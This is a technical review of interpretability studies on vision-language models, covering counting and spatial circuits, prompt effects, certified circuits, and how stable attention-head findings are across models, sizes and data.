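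Dots can be harder for a model to count than objects in photographs. Qwen3-VL-8B counted 73.2% of dot pictures correctly and 88.8% of generated photographs, and all three models that Che and colleagues tested did better on generated photographs than on coloured polygons. A model that counts better in photographs may be using cues that dots don't provide.

The size of a drawn picture also affects accuracy. Hasani and colleagues placed shapes 14 pixels wide on a canvas and doubled the canvas's width and height. In uncrowded pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 55.4% to 33.2%, while the similarly sized InternVL3.5's accuracy rose from 46.2% to 53.9%. Their causal experiments used only patch-sized shapes and don't cover this variation.

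### Stating the task before or after the items

Hasani and colleagues tested for a running tally both with the task stated before the items and with it stated after them. For images, they stated the task first by putting it in the system message. The table compares the two orders in tests where the researchers copied two items from one input into another. The accuracy columns show how well each model counted items of a single kind, and the ranges cover two wordings of the question.

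| Model and input | Influence score, task first | Influence score, task last | Accuracy, task first | Accuracy, task last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, word lists | 0.90 | 0.16 | 92% | 92% |
| Llama 3, word lists | 0.78 | 0.21 | 94% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, images | 0.43 | 0.42 | 42–44% | 31–42% |
| InternVL3.5, images | 0.43 | 0.57 | 56–69% | 92–94% |

Moving the task barely affects the tally score in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, though with only one item patched the score falls from 0.33 to 0.22. Hasani and colleagues describe the tally as most evident when the task comes first, but in InternVL3.5 it is more evident when the task comes last. That model also counts much better in that order, so a stronger tally and better counting may go together.

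The text models don't fit that pattern. They count just as well with the question last, but the tally effect almost disappears. In Qwen2.5-7B, the answer predicted by the tally and the original answer each have a probability of 0.10 in this order, so the patch usually produces some other number. The items still influence the answer, but the model doesn't continue the copied count. The clearest evidence for a tally in any of these models therefore comes from prompts that put the question first, which is not the usual order for a question about an image.

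### Thinking step by step

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Wang and Xu tested how this affects the position signal at an object's name by keeping the question about quarters of a photograph fixed and changing only the instruction after it. The table shows the percentage of answers that switched to the target quarter minus the percentage that did so with a random shift, in percentage points. The photographs come from RefCOCO, a dataset of described objects.

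| Model | "Answer with only the letter" | "Let's think step by step" | Describe where the object is, then give only the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16.9 | 8.1 | 13.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 15.8 | 0.0 | 10.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 23.6 | 0.0 | 16.4 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 40.3 |

In eight of the ten models, the shift had almost no effect at any layer tested under the step-by-step instruction. Wang and Xu conclude that reasoning in text suppresses this route to the answer and that reasoning about what is visible keeps it open. (Janus's low score in the first column reflects the choice of layer. They measured each model where the third prompt worked best, and at its own best layer Janus reached 32.5 points with the letter-only prompt.)

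The result depends on when the researchers read the answer. They compared the scores for A, B, C and D at the first generated token, where a model about to reason would normally write an ordinary word, so those scores may have little to do with its eventual choice. Unlike the step-by-step prompt, the prompt that "keeps the route open" tells the model to answer with only the letter. Adding that instruction to the step-by-step prompt would show whether the difference comes from the kind of reasoning or from how soon the model is due to write a letter.

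Wang and Xu's checks suggest that the route still works at least partly when models write out their reasoning. In one test, three models wrote their reasoning, and shifting the representation of the object's name at layer 16 raised the target letter's logit by 0.31 to 0.54, measured just before the final letter. In another, they shifted the name's representation towards a wrong quarter and let the models write up to 128 tokens. Accuracy under the step-by-step prompt fell by 13 to 16 points in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, InternVL3-14B and Gemma-3-12B. Wang and Xu accept that the immediate effect can vanish even if the signal remains.

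The same direction can also affect the answer from the last prompt token. Under the step-by-step prompt, shifting that token at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed the answer 35.6 percentage points more often than a random shift did. A stronger shift had large effects in LLaVA-OneVision-7B (31.5 points) and InternVL2.5-8B (70.5 points), but at the very end of their decoders, where no layers remain to carry the information forward. There was almost no effect in Gemma-3-12B and 27B. This second route is therefore well supported in one model and uncertain in most of the others.

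The pattern was similar on GQA, a second set of photographs. The step-by-step prompt had the same effect on the object word in nine of ten models. In the six models with full results, the most effective layer was within eight layers of its position on the first set, though that is a loose match in decoders with about 30 layers.

### Two routes from the image

The July 2026 paper *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* describes, more generally, two routes by which visual information reaches the last prompt token. On the direct route, it comes straight from the image tokens. On the text-mediated route, the question's tokens collect it first, and the last prompt token reads it from them. Which route a model uses depends largely on the task, but also on the kind of data and the design of the prompt. The text-mediated route remains available even for tasks the model normally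 solves by the direct route, and the question's tokens then contain enough information to recover the answer.

If so, an attention knockout on one prompt shows only which route the model needs for that prompt. Che and colleagues found that patching the instruction hardly affected the count, but they used only one wording, with the question after the image. With a different wording, some information about the count could pass through the instruction.

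The form of the answer can matter as much as the wording of the prompt. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) compares prompts that ask for one matching panel of an image with prompts that ask for a list. The experiment stopped certain "relay" heads at the token just before the answer from attending to the text. The first answer survived in 7.8% of cases with the single-answer prompt and 66.8% with the list prompt, because the model could also find the matching panels directly from the image at the token before the list. Testing only the single-answer prompt would have made the relay heads seem nearly indispensable.

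### What the usual choice of data hides

Most circuit studies use one-word answers, and some require them. Kelly Cui and colleagues, for example, used a system message to tell the models to respond in one token. Such short answers hide any uncertainty about the answer. Che and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether there were K objects in a photograph, for every K from 0 to 100. The model answered yes to a narrow range of numbers when the objects were few and clear, and to a wide, irregular range when they were crowded or blurred. Patching that only widened or narrowed this range might never change the single number the model gives.

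Researchers also often discard the questions a model gets wrong. Kelly Cui and colleagues kept a pair of pictures only if the model answered both correctly. After they removed the encoder's position signal, this filter left 18 to 46 pairs for each diagonal relation in Qwen2-VL-7B, and none for some relations in Qwen2-VL-2B. The finding that the decoder can determine the order itself therefore comes from the minority of pictures where it succeeded. If a model has one method that usually works and another that usually fails, studying only its correct answers will mostly reveal the first.

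Testing a model only with fixed prompt templates can make a shortcut look like its general method. Hasani and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B relies heavily on commas when it counts the items in a list. Its accuracy on repeated words fell from 92% to 8% when they replaced some commas with random separators, but was at least 97% when they removed all separators. The model can evidently count without commas, but an experiment that used only ordinary lists would mostly reveal the method that depends on them.

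Pictures of a few well-separated objects on plain backgrounds make patching precise, but they also remove much of what makes counting and spatial judgement hard. In a photograph, for example, counting cups depends on whether a half-hidden cup is treated as one object and whether its reflection is treated as another.

### Guaranteeing a stable circuit

Even with the same kind of image and prompt, a search may return a different circuit if a few examples change. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a method that limits this. It can be wrapped around most ways of searching for a circuit:

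1. Delete each example from the dataset at random, with a probability of 60% in their main image experiments.
2. Search for the circuit in what remains, and repeat this for 1,000 random deletions.
3. Keep a part if more than 95% of the searches include it, and reject it if more than 95% leave it out. Treat the rest as undecided and leave them out of the circuit.

The guarantee covers any set of up to r additions, removals or replacements in the original dataset, with 99.9% confidence:

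r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

Here p is the probability of deletion and τ is the required share of searches. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is 1, so the guarantee covers a change to one example. To cover five changes with the same τ, p would have to be about 0.89, which leaves about 11% of the examples for each search. Anani and colleagues report guarantees for up to 59 changes, but only with larger datasets.

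The formula holds because a changed example can affect a search only if the random deletion leaves it in. The deletion removes all r changed examples with probability pʳ, so the share of searches that include a part can move by at most 1 − pʳ. For one change and p = 0.6, that is 40 percentage points. A part included in 96% of searches will therefore still be included in at least 56%, which is still a majority. But its share could fall below 95%, and the part would then become undecided and drop out of the circuit. The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than that of Anani and colleagues, who state that the part's membership stays the same.

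The method for finding certified circuits was tested on two kinds of image classifier, ResNet and ViT, and on GPT-2 small, but not on a VLM. In GPT-2, the certified circuit for completing the sentence about John and Mary had 12.9% of the connections, compared with 30% for an ordinary circuit, and both circuits always completed it correctly. In ResNet-101, certified circuits recognised 95% of ImageNet photographs using 34% of the parts, while ordinary circuits recognised 83% of the photographs using 70% of the parts.

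Each class's circuit is tested only on photographs of that class, so the accuracy figures for images have the same weakness as those of Żukowska and colleagues. This may help explain why, on one set of difficult photographs, the full ResNet-101 was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits were right 94% of the time.

Running 1,000 searches takes only about 2.4 times as long as running one, because the searches can reuse saved results for each example. Nikankin and colleagues' VLM circuits are also based on scores averaged over prompts, so the same saving should be possible there. But a certificate for black dots would only cover replacing one or a few dot pictures, not switching from dots to photographs. If every picture in the dataset had the same misleading feature, the method could certify the parts that respond to it.

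### Which changes researchers have tested

The table lists the main findings and the image and prompt changes researchers have tested them on. An empty cell means that no study described so far reports that test.

| Finding | Other drawn pictures | Photographs | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The count moves from the image tokens to the last prompt token (Che and colleagues) | | | |
| Certain heads matter most for counting (Che and colleagues) | HeadLens picks out the same three late heads with polygons | Top-20 list similar to that for dots | |
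| The model continues a tally copied from another picture (Hasani and colleagues) | | | Similar with the task before or after the image in Qwen2.5-VL-7B; stronger with it after in InternVL3.5 |
| The encoder is the main source of left and right (Kelly Cui and colleagues; Enhao Cui and colleagues) | Shapes, objects, diagonals and real backgrounds | Strip swaps work in stitched photographs; mirroring works in ordinary ones | Mirroring also moves the boxes that Qwen2.5-VL-7B draws |
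| The model finds the place first, then the colour or name (Assouel and colleagues; Kelly Cui and colleagues) | Squares, shapes, objects and diagonals | Stitched photographs | Completing a description and answering a relation question |
| A position signal at the object's name affects the answer (Kang and colleagues; Wang and Xu) | Objects on random backgrounds | RefCOCO and GQA | Little immediate effect when most models reason step by step, but some effect on the final answer |
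| An object's identity lies mainly in and around its own tokens (Neo and colleagues) | | Found in photographs | Descriptions, yes/no questions and open questions |
| Different heads support the usual colour and the colour shown (Lietzow and colleagues) | | Normal and recoloured photographs | |

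## Do the circuits hold in other models, at larger sizes and when the analysis is repeated?

When researchers repeat an experiment in a second VLM, the results usually broadly agree. Changing the image tokens in early decoder layers affects the answer, and so does changing the last prompt token in late layers. Some of this agreement is inevitable, because any VLM of this design has to move information about the picture from the image tokens to the last position before it can answer. But models can differ in which layers and heads do this.

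### Counting in four models

Che and colleagues repeated their layer-by-layer patching in Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. In the first two, as in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, influence over the count moved from the image tokens to the last prompt token. In LLaVA, the image tokens also lost their influence, but the count seemed to go directly to the tokens the model generated. Che and colleagues suggest that LLaVA never fully developed the routing circuit, which would fit its poor counting.

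The way LLaVA tokenizes numbers could also explain the result. Its decoder is derived from Llama, whose tokenizer separates a digit from the space before it. If LLaVA generates that space first, it doesn't produce the count until the next position, so patching the last prompt token should have little effect. Checking whether LLaVA's first generated token is a space would test this.

The heads that attend to objects or route the count are also at different depths in different models. For their extra training, Che and colleagues chose the layers where these heads were most common: layers 2 and 18 to 22 (of 28) in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 17 to 19 (of 36) in Qwen3-VL-8B, and 0 and 14 (of 32) in LLaVA. Routing therefore happens about halfway through Qwen3-VL's decoder but roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the way through Qwen2.5-VL's. No early layer was chosen in Qwen3-VL, which adds encoder vectors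 to its first decoder layers; this may reduce the need for early heads.

Che and colleagues say Qwen3-VL-8B mirrors Qwen2.5-VL-7B because its important heads are mostly in the middle layers and attend strongly to the image. But the three most important heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B are in layer 26 and attend mostly to text. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the two models share a routing stage than that they share a final stage.

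With HeadLens, the right number appeared among a head's top ten words up to 11% of the time in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's best layer, compared with 1.6% in LLaVA's. Che and colleagues attribute this difference to a more concentrated circuit in Qwen. But LLaVA miscounts about three-quarters of the dot pictures, so its heads would often miss the right number even if they always produced the model's own answer. It would be fairer to compare how often each model's own answer appears.

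### Left and right in five models

The finding that a model looks up a place before a colour is better supported across models. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, copying the last prompt token transferred a place at layers 20 to 22 of 28 in Qwen2-VL-7B, 18 to 21 of 28 in Qwen2-VL-2B, and 22 to 25 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-8B. All these layers are about 60% to 80% of the way through the decoder. This agreement is informative because nothing in the design requires a stage at which the last prompt token carries a place but not yet a colour.

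The results are less consistent across models on where the position information comes from. In Gemma-3-4B, swapping the encoder's output changed the answer when the squares were in a row but not when they were in a column. Yet Gemma correctly answered 93% of "above" questions and 97% of "below" questions about squares. The evidence that the encoder is the main source therefore covers only left and right in this model, and its decoder may work out above and below.

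Pixtral-12B is the other exception. It answered so few questions correctly that Kelly Cui and colleagues could use only 50 pairs of pictures per test instead of 100. The prompt is a more likely cause of the wrong answers than a weak position signal. On stitched What'sUp photographs, Pixtral scored 44% when it had to complete a sentence with the object's name and 97% when the question offered two names, even though the second test required a correct answer with the names in both orders.

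Pixtral can evidently distinguish left from right in photographs. Its layer results come only from sentences it completed correctly, and it may use its encoder differently when it answers an ordinary question. Adding position directions to the encoder's output corrected 12 of its 44 errors on COCO photographs, while adding random directions corrected one. If the position directions do strengthen the encoder's position signal, Pixtral's decoder can use that signal.

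### Position signals in eleven models

Kang and colleagues extracted position signals from the object words in 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The signals form a grid with a left-right and an up-down direction. In some models these directions were highly correlated, so those models may not fully separate the two. Steering with the signals worked better in models that answered more spatial questions correctly. But the models also differ in their training data, encoders and size, so this result doesn't show that clearer signals cause better answers.

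Kang and colleagues tested whether the signals in LLaVA-1.5-7B, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B could be a simple transformation of the position codes. A linear map limited to three dimensions accounted for 85% to 90% of the variation in the signals, while one limited to two dimensions accounted for 46% to 61%. A flat grid should need only two dimensions, and they suggest that the third records distance from the centre. They scored each map on the positions used to fit it, so the figures may be somewhat too high.

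The same error can have different causes in different models. When LLaVA-1.5-7B and Llama-3.2-Vision-11B answered wrongly, they tended to have the objects in the wrong order. To find out why, Kang and colleagues blurred either the object or another part of each photograph. Relative to blurring the object, blurring other areas mattered more on the questions LLaVA got wrong than on those it got right. Llama showed no such difference. Kang and colleagues conclude that LLaVA's encoder often fails to find the object, while Llama loses the object's position after the encoder. The evidence about LLaVA is stronger, because the lack of a difference in Llama doesn't show where its error arises.

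### Comparing sizes within a family

Comparing LLaVA with Qwen mixes the effect of size with differences in training and design. Comparisons within one model family are better, but few exist, and in most of those with detailed results the larger model is two to four times the size of the smaller one.

Qwen2-VL-2B and 7B have the same type of vision encoder and the same number of decoder layers. In both, swapping strips of image tokens changed the answer, but swapping only the squares did not. On COCO photographs, however, the 2B model answered 60% of the left-right and above-below questions correctly, while the 7B model, tested on fewer questions, answered 96% correctly. Since the encoders are alike, most of this gap probably comes from how well the decoder uses their output. That complicates Kelly Cui and colleagues' conclusion that developers should prioritise better encoders.

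Lietzow and colleagues compared two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and PaliGemma 2 in their experiment on usual and unusual colours. The first row of the table gives accuracy on recoloured pictures when the question asked for the object's usual colour. The last row gives the share of correct answers to that question that changed when they disabled only the most influential promoting head.

| | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | PaliGemma 2 3B | PaliGemma 2 10B |
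|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the usual colour | 17.7% | 55.7% | 32.4% | 44.6% |
| Promoting heads | 9 of 576 | 21 of 784 | 8 of 208 | 12 of 672 |
| Answers changed, one head disabled | 41.1% | 9.4% | 58.7% | 18.1% |

In both families, the larger model depends much less on any single head. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, turning off all the promoting heads together changed some answers, but 85.5% of those answers stayed the same when each head was turned off alone. If this pattern continues, testing one head at a time will miss more of the circuit in larger models.

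The difference may arise partly because a model with more heads can divide the same work among more of them. The larger models may also be more confident. Only 73 pictures qualified for the test of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, compared with 212 for the 7B model. If the smaller model barely preferred the right answer on many of those 73, disabling one head could easily change its answers.

A head in the smaller Qwen model has no obvious counterpart in the larger one, because the 3B model has 36 decoder layers with 16 heads each and the 7B model has 28 layers with 28 heads each. Researchers can compare heads by function and approximate depth, but not by layer and head number.

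In Kang and colleagues' steering experiment, model family mattered more than size. Steering the object words reversed far more answers in both Qwen models (3B and 7B) than in LLaVA-7B or LLaVA-13B. When they instead took vectors from the words "left" and "right" and added them back to those words, the share of reversed answers fell with size in both families, from 19% to 6% in Qwen and from 30% to 8% in LLaVA. The larger models may store position more strictly at the object words, or they may be harder to disturb. Rates for random vectors in these four models would help distinguish these explanations.

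### The largest models studied

Nikankin and colleagues studied the largest models with a tested counting circuit, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. Pang and colleagues probed the larger Qwen3-VL-32B but did not intervene on its activations. For spatial questions, Wang and Xu shifted activations in Gemma-3-27B, but the detailed tracing of left and right used models with at most 12 billion parameters. For recognising and locating objects, Schaumlöffel and colleagues tested attention heads one by one in models as large as LLaVA-1.5-13B.

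The strongest current models are closed, so outside researchers can't patch their activations. Kelly Cui and colleagues list closed models among the cases their work doesn't settle. Their results may not apply to a closed model, even one that answers the same questions correctly. Pixtral and Qwen2-VL-7B both answer most of the COCO questions correctly, but patching them gave different results.

Simple spatial questions are becoming too easy to be useful for studying models' errors. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 434 of 440 COCO questions and 622 of 625 What'sUp questions correctly, which left nine errors to study. Counting is still hard for this model. Before extra training, it was right on only 35% of pictures with 11 to 20 dots. Relations among three objects, such as "between", may be more informative than left and right, but Kelly Cui and colleagues have not traced them.

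### Finding the same heads again

A search may pick different heads in the same model when the pictures change. Lietzow and colleagues tested this by dividing each model's pictures into five parts and repeating the search five times, leaving out a different part each time. In 19 of the 25 searches, they found exactly the same promoting heads as when they used all the pictures. The Jaccard overlap with the list from all the pictures never fell below 0.88.

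This test is fairly lenient because each search used 80% of the original pictures, and any two searches had three-quarters of their pictures in common. Running the search separately on two halves of the pictures and comparing the results would be stricter.

They also ran the search on new images from WHOOPS!, a collection of generated images that defy common sense. One shows a snowplow clearing sand, and the two questions should lead the model to answer "snow" or "sand". The last two columns of the table compare the heads found on these images with the original heads. The overlap in the last column is calculated from the published counts, so it also accounts for heads that appeared only in the new search.

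| Model | Original promoting heads | Searches with exactly the same heads | Lowest overlap | Found again on WHOOPS! | Overlap with WHOOPS! list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9 | 4 of 5 | 0.90 | 8 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21 | 4 of 5 | 0.95 | 19 | 0.76 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 24 | 1 of 5 | 0.88 | 20 | 0.67 |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 8 | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 7 | 0.88 |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 12 | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 12 | 0.86 |

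Most of the original heads reappear, even though the new searches used only 17 to 33 images per model. They also found heads that were not in the original sets, including five in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which lowers the overlap. Disabling the heads found on WHOOPS! changed 38% to 59% of the "usually" answers and 4% to 14% of the "here" answers. The difference was statistically significant in every model except LLaVA-NeXT-7B.

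Most answers on WHOOPS! aren't colours, so the heads can't be specific to colour. This is consistent with some of them helping to produce whatever short answer the model has reached.

A counting experiment by a different team, Che and colleagues, allows an unplanned comparison. Of the 21 promoting heads that Lietzow and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, nine are also among Che and colleagues' top 20 for counting. Two random lists of these lengths would share about 0.5 heads on average. The nine shared heads are the three in layer 26 and six in layers 19 to 22.

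The heads ranked fourth and fifth for counting are missing from the other list. Both give at least 90% of their attention to the image, so they are better candidates for heads that help specifically with counting. But they could also be missing because Lietzow and colleagues' search overlooks heads that do the same thing for both questions.

### Borderline heads

In the five-part test, only heads near the cut-off moved on or off a list. Lietzow and colleagues listed a head if its score was more than two standard deviations from the average, and the heads that moved were between 1.9 and 2.4 standard deviations away. LLaVA-NeXT-7B had the longest list and the most changes.

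The same problem affects any list with a cut-off, including Che and colleagues' threshold of 0.05 for counting heads. They averaged each head's score over 100 pairs of pictures. Suppose a head's effect varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.2. The uncertainty in its average is then

standard error = 0.2 / √100 = 0.02

and a 95% interval extends about 0.04 either way. A head with a measured score of 0.054 could have a true average anywhere from about 0.015 to 0.093, so another 100 pairs might well put it below the threshold. With 50 pairs, the interval would extend about 0.055 either way. A head that scores 0.80 is safe in both cases.

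Testing hundreds of heads makes this worse. If 700 heads had a true average of 0.01, each would have about a 2.3% chance of scoring above the 0.05 threshold with 100 pairs, so about 16 would pass by luck. The real spread may differ from this example's, but halving the uncertainty always takes four times as many pairs. Publishing an interval for each head would be more useful than a count of how many passed.

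Kelly Cui and colleagues ran their patching experiments on Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemma-3-4B with 50 pairs, then doubled this to 100 where they could and compared the results. Across 132 combinations of experiment, model, picture type and direction, the largest effect in any layer changed by a median of 0.010, on a scale where a complete switch from one answer to the other is 2. Of the 119 combinations they could test statistically, five differed significantly at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce.

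The clear effects were the most stable. For swaps of whole strips, the median change was 0.005 in Qwen and 0.012 in Gemma. For swaps of only the squares, where the effect was weak or unreliable, the median changes were 0.044 and 0.061, and the largest were 0.19 and 0.23. It is therefore safe to conclude that strips matter more than squares, but the exact size of the squares' effect is less certain.

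The check provides little evidence about the decoder's backup signal. After Kelly Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's position information, the models answered very few questions correctly. As a result, 13 of the 24 combinations gained no new pairs, and their results could hardly change.

Averages over many pictures are easier to reproduce than lists of heads. Kang and colleagues extracted their position signals using 6, 20 and 56 pairs of objects, and the signals for each position clustered closely. Signals from the question "Is there an x or y in the image?" also matched those from a left-right question. The analysis doesn't use a cut-off to select heads or positions, so a small change in the data changes the result only slightly.

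### When the search changes the circuit

Even with unlimited photographs, the circuit found can depend on the order in which connections are tested. When Żukowska and colleagues search for the circuit for one class, such as zebras, they test connections one at a time and permanently drop those that seem unimportant. If two connections carry the same information, the search can drop the first because the second still works, and must then keep the second. If the two connections were tested in the opposite order, the search would keep the first instead.

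Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, avoids lists by giving every connection a score:

score = average of (performance measure without the connection − performance measure of the full model)

Two circuits are then similar if they rank the connections in a similar order. Sun applied this to addition in Gemma-2-2B, a text model with more than 79,000 connections. Sun divided the problems into 64 groups by how many digits each number had, from one to eight, and computed a separate set of scores for each group.

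The number of circuits the model appears to have depends on how similar two rankings must be to count as the same. With a required correlation of 0.4, all 64 groups belonged to one family. At 0.6, they split into about five families, with separate ones for problems where the first number was longer and those where the second was longer. The model's accuracy also differed between these cases, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points, although swapping the two numbers doesn't change the sum.

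A similar analysis would be useful for studying counting in VLMs, because the published head scores combine pictures with different numbers of dots. Researchers could score the heads separately for pictures of two, five and nine dots and compare the rankings. They would also need to compare two separate samples of five-dot pictures to see how much the rankings vary when the number of dots stays the same.
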